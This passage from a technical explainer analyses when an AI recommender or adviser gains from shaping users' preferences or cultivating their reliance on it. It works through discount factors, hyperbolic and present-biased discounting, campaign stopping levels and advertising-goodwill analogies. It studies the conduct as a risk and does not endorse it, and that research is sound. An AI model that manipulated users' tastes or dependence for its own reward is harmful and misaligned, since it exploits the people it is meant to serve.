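V = −c + γg/(1 − γ) = g/(1 − γ) − (c + g).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives g − (1 − γ)(c + g), which approaches g as γ approaches 1, because the weight on the cost shrinks to zero. For a single fading change, V approaches the finite number g/(1 − ρ) − c, so multiplying it by 1 − γ gives zero in the limit. A policy of repeated upkeep earns a profit every cycle, and multiplying the discounted value of those profits by 1 − γ gives, in the limit, the profit per cycle divided by n.

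γ* is below 1 exactly when an average-reward agent finds upkeep worthwhile, so a sufficiently patient discounting agent will find shaping worthwhile in the same cases.

But the discounted calculation also distinguishes between policies with the same long-run average. For a very patient agent, a single detour gains nearly 10 plays at ρ = 0.95 and loses 5 at ρ = 0.8.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. The idea goes back to *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962). Blackwell treated the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones and proved that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

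Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. For a fixed policy, the discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless the values are always equal, they cross at only finitely many discount factors. A finite problem has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking of these policies never changes. The *Blackwell discount factor* is Grand-Clément and Petrik's term for a discount factor above which every best policy is also Blackwell optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood, in 1966, with the related result that the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy.

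If the only policies are to take the detour at once or never, their values cross once, at γ*. For a permanent taste, the recommender switches to the detour at γ = 0.909 and doesn't switch back as γ rises. Blackwell optimality also settles the ties, selecting a single detour at ρ = 0.95 and no detour at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.9 even the undiscounted totals are equal, but the cost comes before the gains, so every agent with γ below 1 prefers to leave the taste alone. Dewanto and Gallagher give a similar three-state example, in which two policies have equal averages and equal totals but only one is Blackwell optimal.

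*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a finite-horizon problem has a Blackwell discount factor below 1 and that a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted sum. If the music recommender has 15 weeks and ρ is 0.95, the detour is worthwhile without discounting and for any γ above about 0.996, but not at γ = 0.99.

The threshold can be much closer to 1 than that. In the endless music case, a retention of 0.9001 makes the total gain barely larger than the cost and puts γ* at 0.9999, an effective horizon of about 10,000 weeks. Thresholds can also be extreme because a problem has many states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which the effective horizon at the threshold roughly doubles with every three states added. A designer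 who sets γ to 0.99 therefore can't assume that the agent behaves like an infinitely patient one.

Setting γ extremely close to 1 makes policies hard to compare numerically. At γ = 0.999999, playing Band A forever is worth 20 million plays, and one fading detour at ρ = 0.95 changes this by about 10. An algorithm that estimates values with even a tiny error will miss the difference. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that, for this reason, computation with limited precision can fail to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

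The theorem also applies only to finite problems. In Oberman's model, reliance can take any value between 0 and 1, and without decay a more patient adviser always has a reason to build more of it. With the costs and gains of the earlier example and no end to the session, the best policy builds reliance for 64 rounds at γ = 0.95 and for 229 rounds at γ = 0.99. The number keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all sufficiently patient advisers. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives another counterexample, in which the agent plans for the worst case among many possible environments, and the better of two actions switches infinitely often as γ approaches 1. For such an agent, shaping could be worthwhile at one high discount factor but not at a higher one.

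### The criteria compared

The table treats one act of shaping at the start, except where it mentions upkeep.

| Criterion | One-off cost c | Permanent gain (ρ = 1) | Fading gain (ρ < 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum without end | Counts in full | Pays if γ > c/(g + c) | Pays if γ > c/(g + cρ) |
| Undiscounted sum over H periods | Counts in full | Pays if H > 1 + c/g | Pays if H > 1 + ln(1 − c(1 − ρ)/g)/ln ρ; never if g/(1 − ρ) ≤ c |
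| Discounted sum over H periods | Counts in full | Pays if γ > c/(g + c) and H exceeds the discounted payback horizon | Pays if γ > c/(g + cρ) and H exceeds the discounted payback horizon |
| Long-run average | Vanishes | Always pays | One act has no effect; upkeep pays if g/(1 − ρ) > c |
| Blackwell optimality | Matters only when averages tie | Always pays | One act pays if g/(1 − ρ) > c |

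## Adapt the calculation to hyperbolic discounting

A discount factor γ reduces a reward by the same fraction for every week of delay. People and other animals tend to discount differently. They mark a reward down steeply for the first short delay and only slightly for the same delay later on. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes this pattern by giving a reward t periods away the weight

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

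where a larger k means a more impatient agent. With k = 1, a play next week counts as half a play now, and a play ten weeks away counts as 1/11. After 100 weeks the weight is still about 0.01, whereas at γ = 0.9 it would be about 0.00003.

An AI agent might discount hyperbolically because its designers copied human time preferences, or because it doesn't know how long its task will last. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* explains the second case, following Sozou. Suppose the task has a constant but unknown risk of ending in each period, called the hazard rate. If the agent's beliefs about this rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance that the task survives t periods is 1/(1 + kt), which the agent uses as its discount weight. The weight falls more slowly later on because a task that has lasted 50 weeks probably has a low risk of ending.

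The hyperbolic discounting literature cited below is about decisions in general. The results for preference shaping come from putting hyperbolic discount weights into the basic model of cost, gain and retention.

### Permanent and fading changes

With hyperbolic weights, the value of one act of shaping is

V = −c + g[d(1) + ρd(2) + ρ²d(3) + …].

For a permanent change with k = 1, the bracket is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, as it does for any other k. With no end date, a permanent change is therefore eventually worth any finite cost, but breaking even can take extremely long. In the music case, the extra plays have a total discounted value of 3.6 plays after one year and 5.8 after ten. They make up for the 10 plays lost to the detour after about 33,600 weeks, or nearly 650 years.

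This result depends entirely on rewards in the remote future. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, suggest raising 1 + kt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite. With k = 1 and a power of 1.1, the extra plays from a permanent taste are worth 9.6 in total, so the detour becomes a loss. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that a power above 1 keeps the total value finite whenever rewards are bounded. At a power of exactly 1, even playing Band A forever has infinite value, and only the difference between two policies is meaningful. Few conclusions about a real system should depend on whether the power is exactly 1 or slightly above it.

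If the taste fades, the sum converges and there is a threshold again. For k = 1 the value is

V = −c + g(−ln(1 − ρ) − ρ)/ρ².

At ρ = 0.95 the extra plays are worth only 2.3 plays today. The recommender would recover its 10 plays only if the taste lost less than about 1/60,000 of its strength each week. Less impatient agents can benefit from shorter-lived changes, and the table lists the highest k at which shaping still breaks even. For comparison with γ*, it also lists the delay at which each kind of agent, at its break-even point, values a reward at half its immediate value.

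| Retention ρ | Value of extra plays at k = 1 | Break-even k | Weeks until weight halves, hyperbolic | Weeks until weight halves, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | pays at any k | – | 7 |
| 0.99 | 3.7 | 0.28 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.079 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.92 | 1.9 | 0.024 | 42 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | never pays | – | – |

At ρ = 0.99, much of the gain arrives late, when hyperbolic weights fall slowly, so a hyperbolic agent can be more impatient than an exponential one over the first few weeks and still benefit. At ρ = 0.92, most of the gain arrives early, when the weights fall fastest, so a hyperbolic agent has to be more patient than an exponential one over those weeks to benefit. The condition g/(1 − ρ) > c is still necessary because no weight is above 1.

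### Why the agent changes its plan

A positive V means shaping now is better than never shaping. An exponential discounter that finds one act of shaping worthwhile has no reason to delay it, because waiting only shrinks a positive value. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer to shape later, and may change its mind when the time comes.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising in the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results in the step after that has a reward of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. A recommender that needs several weeks to shape a user's taste could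 stop partway for the same reason, leaving the user with a half-formed taste that it never uses.

The agent changes its mind because it restarts the discount curve at every step. At the start, the benefit counts for two-thirds as much as the exercise (1/3 against 1/2). One step later, it counts for only half as much as the exercise. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the weights it uses later are a constant multiple of the weights it used at the start. If the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting satisfies this condition, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955.

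### Present bias

The arithmetic is simpler with *present bias*, which multiplies all future reward by a single extra factor β, below 1, so the weights become 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits this form to the economist Laibson, who used it to approximate hyperbolic discounting while keeping the algebra manageable.

Shaping now costs c at full weight, but all of the gain carries the factor β:

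V(now) = −c + βγg/(1 − γρ).

This is positive when

γ > c/(βg + cρ).

If the agent considers today whether to shape in the next period, the factor β applies to the cost as well:

V(next) = βγ[−c + γg/(1 − γρ)].

The bracket is the ordinary value of shaping, so V(next) is positive when γ is above the ordinary γ*. If γ is between the two thresholds, the agent plans to shape next week, but when next week comes it finds that shaping isn't worthwhile and plans to do it the week after.

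In the music case with γ = 0.95 and a permanent taste, an agent without present bias would gain 9 plays from the detour. The table gives the two values in this case for three levels of present bias.

| Present bias β | Threshold for shaping now | Value of shaping now | Value today of shaping next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.952 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.943 | +1.4 | +5.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.913 | +8.05 | +8.12 |

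At β = 0.6 the detour is worth taking now, but taking it next week looks better. A *naive* agent, which expects to carry out its plans, therefore waits. The next week it faces the same choice and waits again, so it never shapes the user's taste. The same happens even at β = 0.95.

For a permanent change, there is a simple test of whether a naive agent prefers shaping now to waiting a week. By waiting, it reduces the weight on the cost from 1 to d(1) and loses the first week's gain, which is worth g·d(1). Shaping now is better only if

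d(1) > c/(c + g).

The right side is the ordinary break-even discount factor, which is 0.909 in the music case. With present bias, d(1) is βγ, so at γ = 0.95 the recommender shapes preferences immediately only if β is above 0.957. With hyperbolic discounting, d(1) is 1/(1 + k), so it does this only if k is below g/c, which is 0.1 here.

At k = 1 the recommender prefers to wait more than one week. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) points out that the weight on one more step of delay rises from 1/2 at the start to 10/11 at step nine. In the music case 10/11 is also the break-even value, so in week 0 the recommender rates weeks 9 and 10 as equally good for the detour and better than any other week. If it restarts the curve each week, it keeps postponing the detour to nine or ten weeks later and never takes it.

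These calculations assume that waiting doesn't change the cost or gain of the detour. If a naive recommender with β = 0.6 knows that week 40 is its last chance to play Band B, it waits until then and shapes the person's preferences, because +1.4 is better than nothing. With β = 0.5, it doesn't shape them even then. Because a deadline can end postponement, postponement is a weak safeguard.

### Agents that foresee their own postponing

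A *sophisticated* agent knows that it will reconsider every week. Lattimore and Hutter model its decisions as a game in which each time step has a separate player, who chooses one action using their own discount weights. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player would gain by departing from on their turn.

At β = 0.5, no player in the music case is willing to give up plays for the detour, so the sophisticated agent never shapes either. But it would give up as much as 4.3 plays today to bind itself to shape next week, for example by fixing next week's playlist now. A naive agent would give up nothing for this because it already expects to follow its plan.

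At β = 0.6, shaping now is worth 1.4. If the agent expects to take the detour τ weeks from now instead, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.95^τ × 9. This is 1.42 for 26 weeks and 1.35 for 27, so the agent will wait at most 26 weeks. Every schedule with detour dates 27 weeks apart is an equilibrium, because on each date the next one is too far away to wait for. The first date can fall in any week from 0 to 26, and the agent needs only one detour because the taste is permanent.

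The model alone doesn't determine which of these schedules the agent follows. Lattimore and Hutter find the same ambiguity in their example, which has two equilibria with different rewards, and regard it as another reason to use time-consistent discounting. In the music case, setting a last chance to shape the person's preferences removes the ambiguity. If that chance comes in week 40, the agent shapes them 27 weeks earlier, in week 13. The naive agent would wait until week 40.

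### Fixed and replanned policies

Whether a trained agent postpones shaping depends on how training turns its discount weights into a policy. Skalse and Abate note that "optimal" no longer has a single meaning once preferences change over time. The table compares four possibilities for a permanent taste, with γ = 0.95 in the two cases of present bias and no last chance.

| How the agent decides | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
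|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a dated plan made in week 0 | Shapes in week 1 | Shapes in week 1 | Shapes in week 9 or 10 |
| Replans every week | Never shapes | Never shapes | Never shapes |
| Foresees its own replanning | Never shapes | Shapes by week 26 | Shapes by about week 33,600 |
| Uses the same rule every week, chosen for its value in week 0 | Never shapes | Shapes in week 0 | Shapes in week 0 |

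The last row applies to an agent whose policy can't depend on which week it is. Every week looks the same to this agent until the user acquires the new taste, so under a fixed rule it must shape the user's taste either at once or never. At β = 0.6, training may also fail to settle on a rule. If the current rule is never to shape, shaping now looks better by 1.4 plays. If the current rule is always to shape, waiting a week looks better, at 5.1 plays against 1.4 for shaping now. An algorithm that estimates the value of waiting from its current rule could therefore switch back and forth between the two rules.

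An agent that uses hyperbolic weights because it is unsure when its task will end has a good reason not to restart the curve. Schultheis and colleagues show that its expected hazard rate falls the longer it survives. If it updates its beliefs accordingly, its weights after nine weeks are the original weights rescaled, and its plan stays the same. It therefore belongs in the first row and would shape in week 9 or 10.

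Lattimore and Hutter also prove a bound on how much an agent can lose, as judged at the start, by changing its plans. If the weights change little from one step to the next, the bound is small, so rounding errors do little harm. But the bound sums these changes over all the steps that matter, so many small changes can make it large. At β = 0.95, for example, the present bias is slight, yet the recommender keeps postponing the detour and loses its whole benefit.

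### Hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning

Standard algorithms estimate the value of a state as the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) explains why this relation fails when discounting isn't exponential, and proposes a method that doesn't rely on it. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) instead uses the fact that 1/(1 + kt) is the average of γᵏᵗ over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1, so an agent can learn separate value estimates for several discount factors and combine them into an approximately hyperbolic one.

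The paper first tested the method on a choice between paths, where longer paths led to larger rewards but carried an unknown risk at each step. The combined estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for a single discount factor. An agent with a single discount factor of γ = 0.975 still chose the correct path. The test involved only one decision, so the agent had no chance to postpone anything. On Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent improved on a strong baseline in 14 of 19 games. A version that learned the same estimates but acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well, which suggests that the improvement came from learning over several horizons rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

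Schultheis and colleagues object that this method's policy ignores elapsed time and so can't reproduce changes of mind. Moghimi and colleagues add that its objective "resets at every time step", as in the second row of the table. Their own agent keeps track of time and follows the objective set at the start. Trained on 50 Atari games with hyperbolic weights, it outperformed the resetting version in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. It still did considerably better than a resetting agent that was also given the time.

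These results are game scores, so they don't measure influence on people. But they give developers a reason to prefer agents that keep to their plans. In the music case, a recommender that kept to its plan would carry out the detour instead of always postponing it.

Other researchers train agents towards the equilibrium instead. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) does this for decisions in continuous time, an area where it describes earlier progress as very limited. If such a method worked for the music recommender, an agent with β = 0.6 would shape the user's taste within the first 27 weeks.

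## Find how much shaping is optimal and when it stops

An agent that benefits from shaping a user's preferences once may benefit more from doing it twice. If every act of shaping had the same cost and brought the same permanent gain, an agent with a discount factor above break-even would never stop. In practice, later acts tend to achieve less, because a user who already loves Band C can't come to like it much more. Oberman includes this limit in his model of an AI adviser and derives how long the adviser should continue shaping the user's preferences.

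Because the model concerns reliance on advice and not what the person wants, applying it to preferences takes some extra assumptions.

### The model

Oberman uses ε for reliance. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds them usually right and stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone, though she still wants to go to the same places.

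After a message that cultivates reliance, its new level is

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ).

The first term is the reliance left after a fraction δ has faded. The second is the growth, which is proportional to 1 − ε, the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. Reliance doesn't grow after a plain answer. With η = 0.1 and no fading, three cultivating messages raise reliance from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271.

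As before, a cultivating message lowers approval once, by c, and each unit of reliance raises approval by α in every round. Oberman assumes the second effect rather than deriving it, reasoning that someone who defers to the adviser second-guesses a given answer less and rates it higher.

The break-even discount factor γ* was derived from the first message alone. Oberman's theorem extends it to whole campaigns by showing that an adviser whose discount factor is at or below γ* should always give plain answers, however reliant the person already is.

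### The stopping level

Suppose first that reliance doesn't fade. A cultivating message sent at reliance ε adds η(1 − ε) to reliance in every later round, so its value is

−c + γαη(1 − ε)/(1 − γ).

This falls as ε rises, and reaches zero at

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

If γ is above γ*, the best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches ε̂, then give plain answers forever. Starting from no reliance, the cultivation phase lasts ln(1 − ε̂)/ln(1 − η) rounds, rounded up.

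Oberman works through the case α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, where γ* is 0.5 and the stopping level simplifies to 2 − 1/γ. At γ = 0.55, the first message is worth 0.022, the second 0.010 and a third −0.001, so the adviser cultivates for two rounds and then stops, with reliance at 0.19. The stopping level is 1/3 at γ = 0.6 and 8/9 at γ = 0.9.

| Discount factor γ | Stopping level ε̂ | Rounds of cultivation | Final reliance |
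|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

The last message pushes reliance slightly above the stopping level. At γ = 0.9 the adviser cultivates reliance for 21 rounds, about twice its effective horizon of 10. In each round it only has to compare the cost of one more message with the gains that follow, so it never needs to look 21 rounds ahead.

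The adviser stops on its own, but Oberman points out that this is not very reassuring, because by then it already has the influence that is optimal for it. As γ approaches 1, the stopping level approaches full reliance.

### Why the campaign comes first

The proof starts from any schedule of cultivating messages and improves it step by step.

If the adviser swaps a plain answer with the cultivating message that follows it, it incurs c one round earlier, which loses c(1 − γ) in present value, and gains the extra approval for one more round, which is worth γαη(1 − ε). The adviser benefits from the swap exactly when reliance is below ε̂. The message is worth sending at all under the same condition, because delaying an act worth V by one round loses (1 − γ)V.

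The reliance added by the last cultivating message in the schedule depends only on how many such messages came before it, not on when the adviser sent them. If this last message has negative value, as in the 15-round sessions, deleting it improves the schedule, and if the schedule stops too soon, adding another message improves it. Repeating these steps turns any schedule into one unbroken run of cultivation followed by plain answers, without lowering the schedule's value. Oberman also solved the γ = 0.55 case numerically, and the result matched the formula to five decimal places.

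### Applying the result to preferences

To apply the formula to preferences, let ε stand for the preference state and replace αη with g, the gain from the first act. The stopping level becomes

1 − c(1 − γ)/(gγ).

In the music case, suppose that each week of Band B moves the user a tenth of the remaining way towards a full taste for Band C, which would bring 10 extra plays a week. The first week then adds 1 play a week, as before. With γ = 0.95 and a permanent taste, the stopping level is 0.47. The recommender would play Band B for seven weeks and gain about 27 plays in present value, compared with 9 for a single week.

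But by leaving out some of what the agent gives up, this calculation sets the stopping level too high when an agent has to stop serving a preference in order to strengthen it. Oberman's adviser collects the extra approval from reliance in every round, including those in which it cultivates more reliance, but the music recommender can't collect extra plays of Band C in a week when it recommends Band B. It gives up 10 plays in its first week of Band B and 11 in the second, because by then Band C would have brought 21. In the third it gives up 11.9. With these rising losses, it should stop after four weeks, with the taste at 0.34 and a total gain of about 19 plays.

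The proof also depends on each act achieving less than the one before. Tastes may not develop like this. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, describe a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people become more likely to continue with some kind of content the deeper they go into it. Suppose one week of Band B has no effect, but a second week adds 3 plays a week permanently. The first week on its own loses 10 plays, so an agent that evaluates only a single act would reject shaping. Yet at γ = 0.95 the two weeks together produce a net gain of about 35 plays, even if the second week also loses 10. When early acts make later ones more effective, the agent has to value whole campaigns, because the break-even point for the first act can be badly misleading.

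### Upkeep when influence fades

If reliance fades, the adviser can't stop for good without losing what it has built. Oberman proves only part of the answer for this case. Plain answers are still best whenever reliance is at or above

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ))/(αηγ),

but they may also be best somewhat below it. The true boundary, b, has no general closed form, and Oberman computed it numerically at four sets of parameters. In all four, the adviser cultivates when reliance is below b, and b is lower than ε̂.

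What happens in the long run depends on how b compares with the highest level that cultivation can sustain. If the adviser cultivates in every round, growth and fading eventually balance at

ε = η/(η + δ).

With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, reliance settles at 2/3. At γ = 0.9, Oberman finds that the boundary b is about 0.739. Reliance settles below it, so the adviser cultivates forever. With α = 1 and c = 0.1, the adviser collects 0.667 per round in the long run. After subtracting c each round, this is 0.567 more than it would get from someone who doesn't rely on it.

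For these parameters the formula for ε̂ gives 0.839, well above the computed boundary, because it accounts only for extra reliance fading by 5 per cent a round. Extra reliance also reduces how much later messages can add, so if the adviser keeps cultivating, the advantage from one extra message shrinks by 15 per cent a round. A unit of reliance added for the next round is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or 4.26, instead of 6.90. With 4.26, the gain from a message equals its cost at 0.739, which matches Oberman's computation. This shortcut works only because the adviser cultivates in every later round. Otherwise, the pattern of later messages would depend on the boundary itself.

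If b is below the balance level, the adviser cultivates until reliance passes b, gives plain answers while it fades, and cultivates again when it drops back below b. Suppose η and δ are unchanged and b is 0.5. From a reliance of 0.49, one cultivating message raises it to 0.517 and one plain answer lowers it to 0.491, so the adviser alternates between the two. To hold reliance near a level ε, it has to cultivate in a fraction of rounds equal to

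δε/(η(1 − ε)).

This is one round in eight at ε = 0.2, half of all rounds at 0.5, and every round at 2/3. In all of Oberman's computations, long-run reliance was within one message's effect of the lower of b and the balance level. The pattern may hold more widely, but he hasn't proved that it does.

Advertisers face a similar problem. Oberman's equation has almost the same form as a model of sales that Vidale and Wolfe proposed in 1957, in which advertising wins over some of the remaining market while existing sales decay. *On optimal advertising policies and equilibria* (Viscolani, 2007) reviews this model and a related one in which advertising builds goodwill. In a long-run example of the goodwill model, optimal spending at equilibrium exactly replaces the goodwill that decays. A firm can set its spending at that level, but Oberman's adviser has only two kinds of message and so has to alternate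 between them. *Optimal Control of the Vidale-Wolfe Advertising Model* finds that the best plan over a limited period can include a "turnpike", a path that the plan follows for part of the time.

### How long people remember

In Oberman's model, the rates at which reliance grows and fades are separate numbers. When preferences come from a person's memory of past choices, the two may be linked. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that shows a menu of k items in each round, out of n in total. The person picks one item, with probabilities that depend on how large a share of her memory each item occupies. A choice made s rounds ago has weight ρˢ. (They write γ for this factor, but it belongs to the person and not to the agent, and it acts like retention.)

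Once a person has a long history of choices, each new choice moves the chosen item's share a fraction 1 − ρ of the remaining way to 1 and multiplies every other share by ρ. The shorter her memory (the smaller ρ is), the faster she acquires and loses tastes.

This can reverse the earlier conclusion that higher retention makes shaping more attractive. Suppose reward rises by α as an item's share goes from 0 to 1, and that the recommender pays c once to bring about a single choice of it. The first period's gain is α(1 − ρ), so the total gain without discounting is α for any length of memory, but with a long memory it arrives later. The break-even discount factor is

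γ* = c/(α(1 − ρ) + cρ).

With c = 10 and α = 20, it rises from 0.667 at ρ = 0.5 to 0.909 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.990 at ρ = 0.99. The calculation assumes that the person doesn't choose the item again. If the recommender earns its later reward by serving the same item, each new choice renews the taste, and upkeep may require no extra effort.

### What a recommender can reach

Agarwal and Brown mainly ask which mixes of choices a recommender can bring about in the long run. They measure its *regret*, the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the best fixed mix in some target set would have earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, then regret per round approaches zero. Under this standard, as under average reward, a one-off loss of reward from changing someone's preferences makes no difference in the long run.

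When people give equal weight to everything they have ever chosen, early choices are hard to undo. Reducing the old choices to half of memory takes as many rounds as have already passed, so after 100 rounds it takes another 100. In the 2022 paper, Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can always match the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how preferences respond. In their proof, the recommender must make an irreversible commitment early to get good results later, but a different commitment may turn out to earn higher rewards. A mix that looks best at the start can also be impossible to sustain, because producing it changes the person's memory in ways that make good outcomes harder to get.

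Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the recommender only with mixes of items that some combination of menus can produce regardless of what the person remembers. If she is willing enough to try every item, these include all sufficiently varied mixes. They take this as an argument for diverse recommendations, because it may be hard to draw people back from narrow habits. The argument applies to shaping in general when the agent doesn't know which preferences will be profitable later. In that case, a permanent change has a further disadvantage, because it limits what the agent can do if rewards change.

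The recommender can reach a much wider range of mixes when the person's memory fades. The 2024 paper considers people who tend to like what they know, so that an item's score stays within a constant factor of its share in memory, apart from a small willingness to explore. If the memory horizon, 1/(1 − ρ), grows with T but more slowly than T, the recommender can do nearly as well as it would with almost any mix, including mixes in which the person picks the most profitable item nearly every time. Apart from constants and logarithms, the guarantee is strongest when the memory horizon is about the square root of T, for example 100 rounds when T is 10,000, because preferences change too quickly to measure accurately if memory is shorter and take too long to shift if it is longer.

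If the memory horizon stays fixed as T grows, the recommender can still reach nearly every mix for people of this kind, as long as rewards rarely change. The algorithm for this case runs a campaign, in which it keeps one target item on the menu for a long stretch and fills the other places with the items the person remembers least. The target becomes increasingly familiar, so she chooses it more and more often.

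| Person's memory | Preferences that follow familiarity | Any preferences that change smoothly with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all past choices equally | Mixes available at every memory | Mixes available at every memory |
| Long, but short compared with T | Nearly every mix | Mixes available at every memory |
| Fixed length | Nearly every mix, if rewards change rarely | No general guarantee, even for mixes available at every memory |

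The results in the top row, and the long-memory results in the last column, also require that the person be willing enough to try every item. Results in the last column are worse for short memories because the best menu can depend on the exact sequence of recent choices. Agarwal and Brown construct preferences for which a recommender would need an impractical number of rounds to learn the best menu for each sequence.

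Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, treat recommendation as one case of steering a system whose state responds to each action. They prove that a controller can't always match the reward of a state it has no way of staying near. Oberman's balance level is a simple example. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, an adviser can't hold reliance at 0.8, however valuable that would be, because even constant cultivation sustains only 2/3.

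A recommender may also fail to find the best mix it could sustain. Agarwal and Brown prove that, for preferences in general, even approximating the reward of that mix is as hard as a standard graph theory problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient algorithm. This holds even when rewards never change and the recommender knows exactly how the person's preferences respond. The difficulty comes from unusually complicated preferences, so it offers little protection to people who simply come to like what they see often.

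## Use the theory of advertising goodwill

In 1962, Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow published a model in which advertising builds a stock of consumer demand, called *goodwill*, that shrinks as people forget unless the firm keeps advertising. The firm spends money now to sell more later, much as the music recommender gives up plays to build a taste. (Low introductory prices that lock customers in are a related investment.) But the firm chooses how much goodwill to build, whereas the recommender in the basic case can only take one detour of fixed size or none. When an agent can choose how much influence to build, there may be no break-even discount factor.

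### The rule for the best stock

Write G for goodwill and A for spending on advertising per period. Goodwill changes at the rate

dG/dt = A − δG,

where δ is the fraction that people forget per period, so it corresponds to 1 − ρ. Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, describes Nerlove and Arrow's firm as a monopolist that maximises its discounted profits at an interest rate r. Let R(G) be what the firm earns per period from a stock G, after production costs but before it pays for advertising. The value of its profits is

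V = ∫ e^(−rt) [R(G) − A] dt.

The equation for goodwill gives A = dG/dt + δG. Substituting this and integrating the dG/dt term by parts gives

V = G₀ + ∫ e^(−rt) [R(G) − (r + δ)G] dt,

where G₀ is the goodwill the firm starts with. Holding one unit of goodwill for one period therefore costs r + δ, made up of r in interest on the money tied up in it and δ to replace what people forget. Since spending no longer appears in the expression, the firm can choose the best stock at each moment separately. It should add goodwill until the last unit earns exactly what it costs to hold:

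R′(G) = r + δ.

In the basic model, shaping breaks even when g/c = i + (1 − ρ). This is Nerlove and Arrow's condition with a fixed gain per unit of cost, but they apply it to the last unit of goodwill instead of to the whole investment.

Grabowski gives the rule in a form that firms can compare with their accounts:

goodwill/sales = (goodwill elasticity × markup)/(r + δ).

The goodwill elasticity is the percentage rise in demand when goodwill rises by 1 per cent, and the markup is the share of the price left after production costs. Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that a monopolist's best markup is 1 divided by the price elasticity, which is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 per cent. Goodwill should therefore be large relative to sales when demand responds strongly to goodwill and weakly to price.

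Suppose a firm has no production costs and earns 10√G per period from a stock of goodwill G. The last unit of goodwill earns 5/√G. At the best stock this equals r + δ, so G = 25/(r + δ)². If r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the best stock is 100. The firm then earns 100 per period and spends 40 of it on upkeep. The published ratio gives the same stock, since the elasticity is 0.5 and the markup is 1, so goodwill should equal 0.5/0.5 = 1 times sales.

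| Interest rate r | Forgetting δ | r + δ | Best stock | Upkeep per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 39 | 15.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 39 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.111 | 2,025 | 22.5 |

Raising either r or δ by 0.3 reduces the stock from 100 to 39, because the stock depends on r and δ only through their sum. Upkeep also depends on δ separately. The firms in the last two rows have the same upkeep, but one holds 81 times as much goodwill as the other. Someone who measured only how much an agent gives up per period to maintain its influence could therefore badly misjudge how much influence it has.

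Grabowski tested the rule on five industries in the 1960s. In cigarettes, soft drinks and cereals, the advertising-to-sales ratios he calculated as optimal were close to the actual ones. This suggests that some firms treat advertising roughly as capital, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide because, as Grabowski points out, sales also affect advertising. His results also suggest that advertising mainly moves people between brands of the same product, so the goodwill he estimated is at most a narrow kind of preference.

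### Why the threshold can disappear

When a firm earns 10√G from its goodwill stock G, impatience reduces how much it invests in advertising, but never to zero. The return on another unit of goodwill rises without limit as the stock approaches zero, so some goodwill is worth buying at any finite cost per unit. Even at r + δ = 50, the firm holds 0.01 units.

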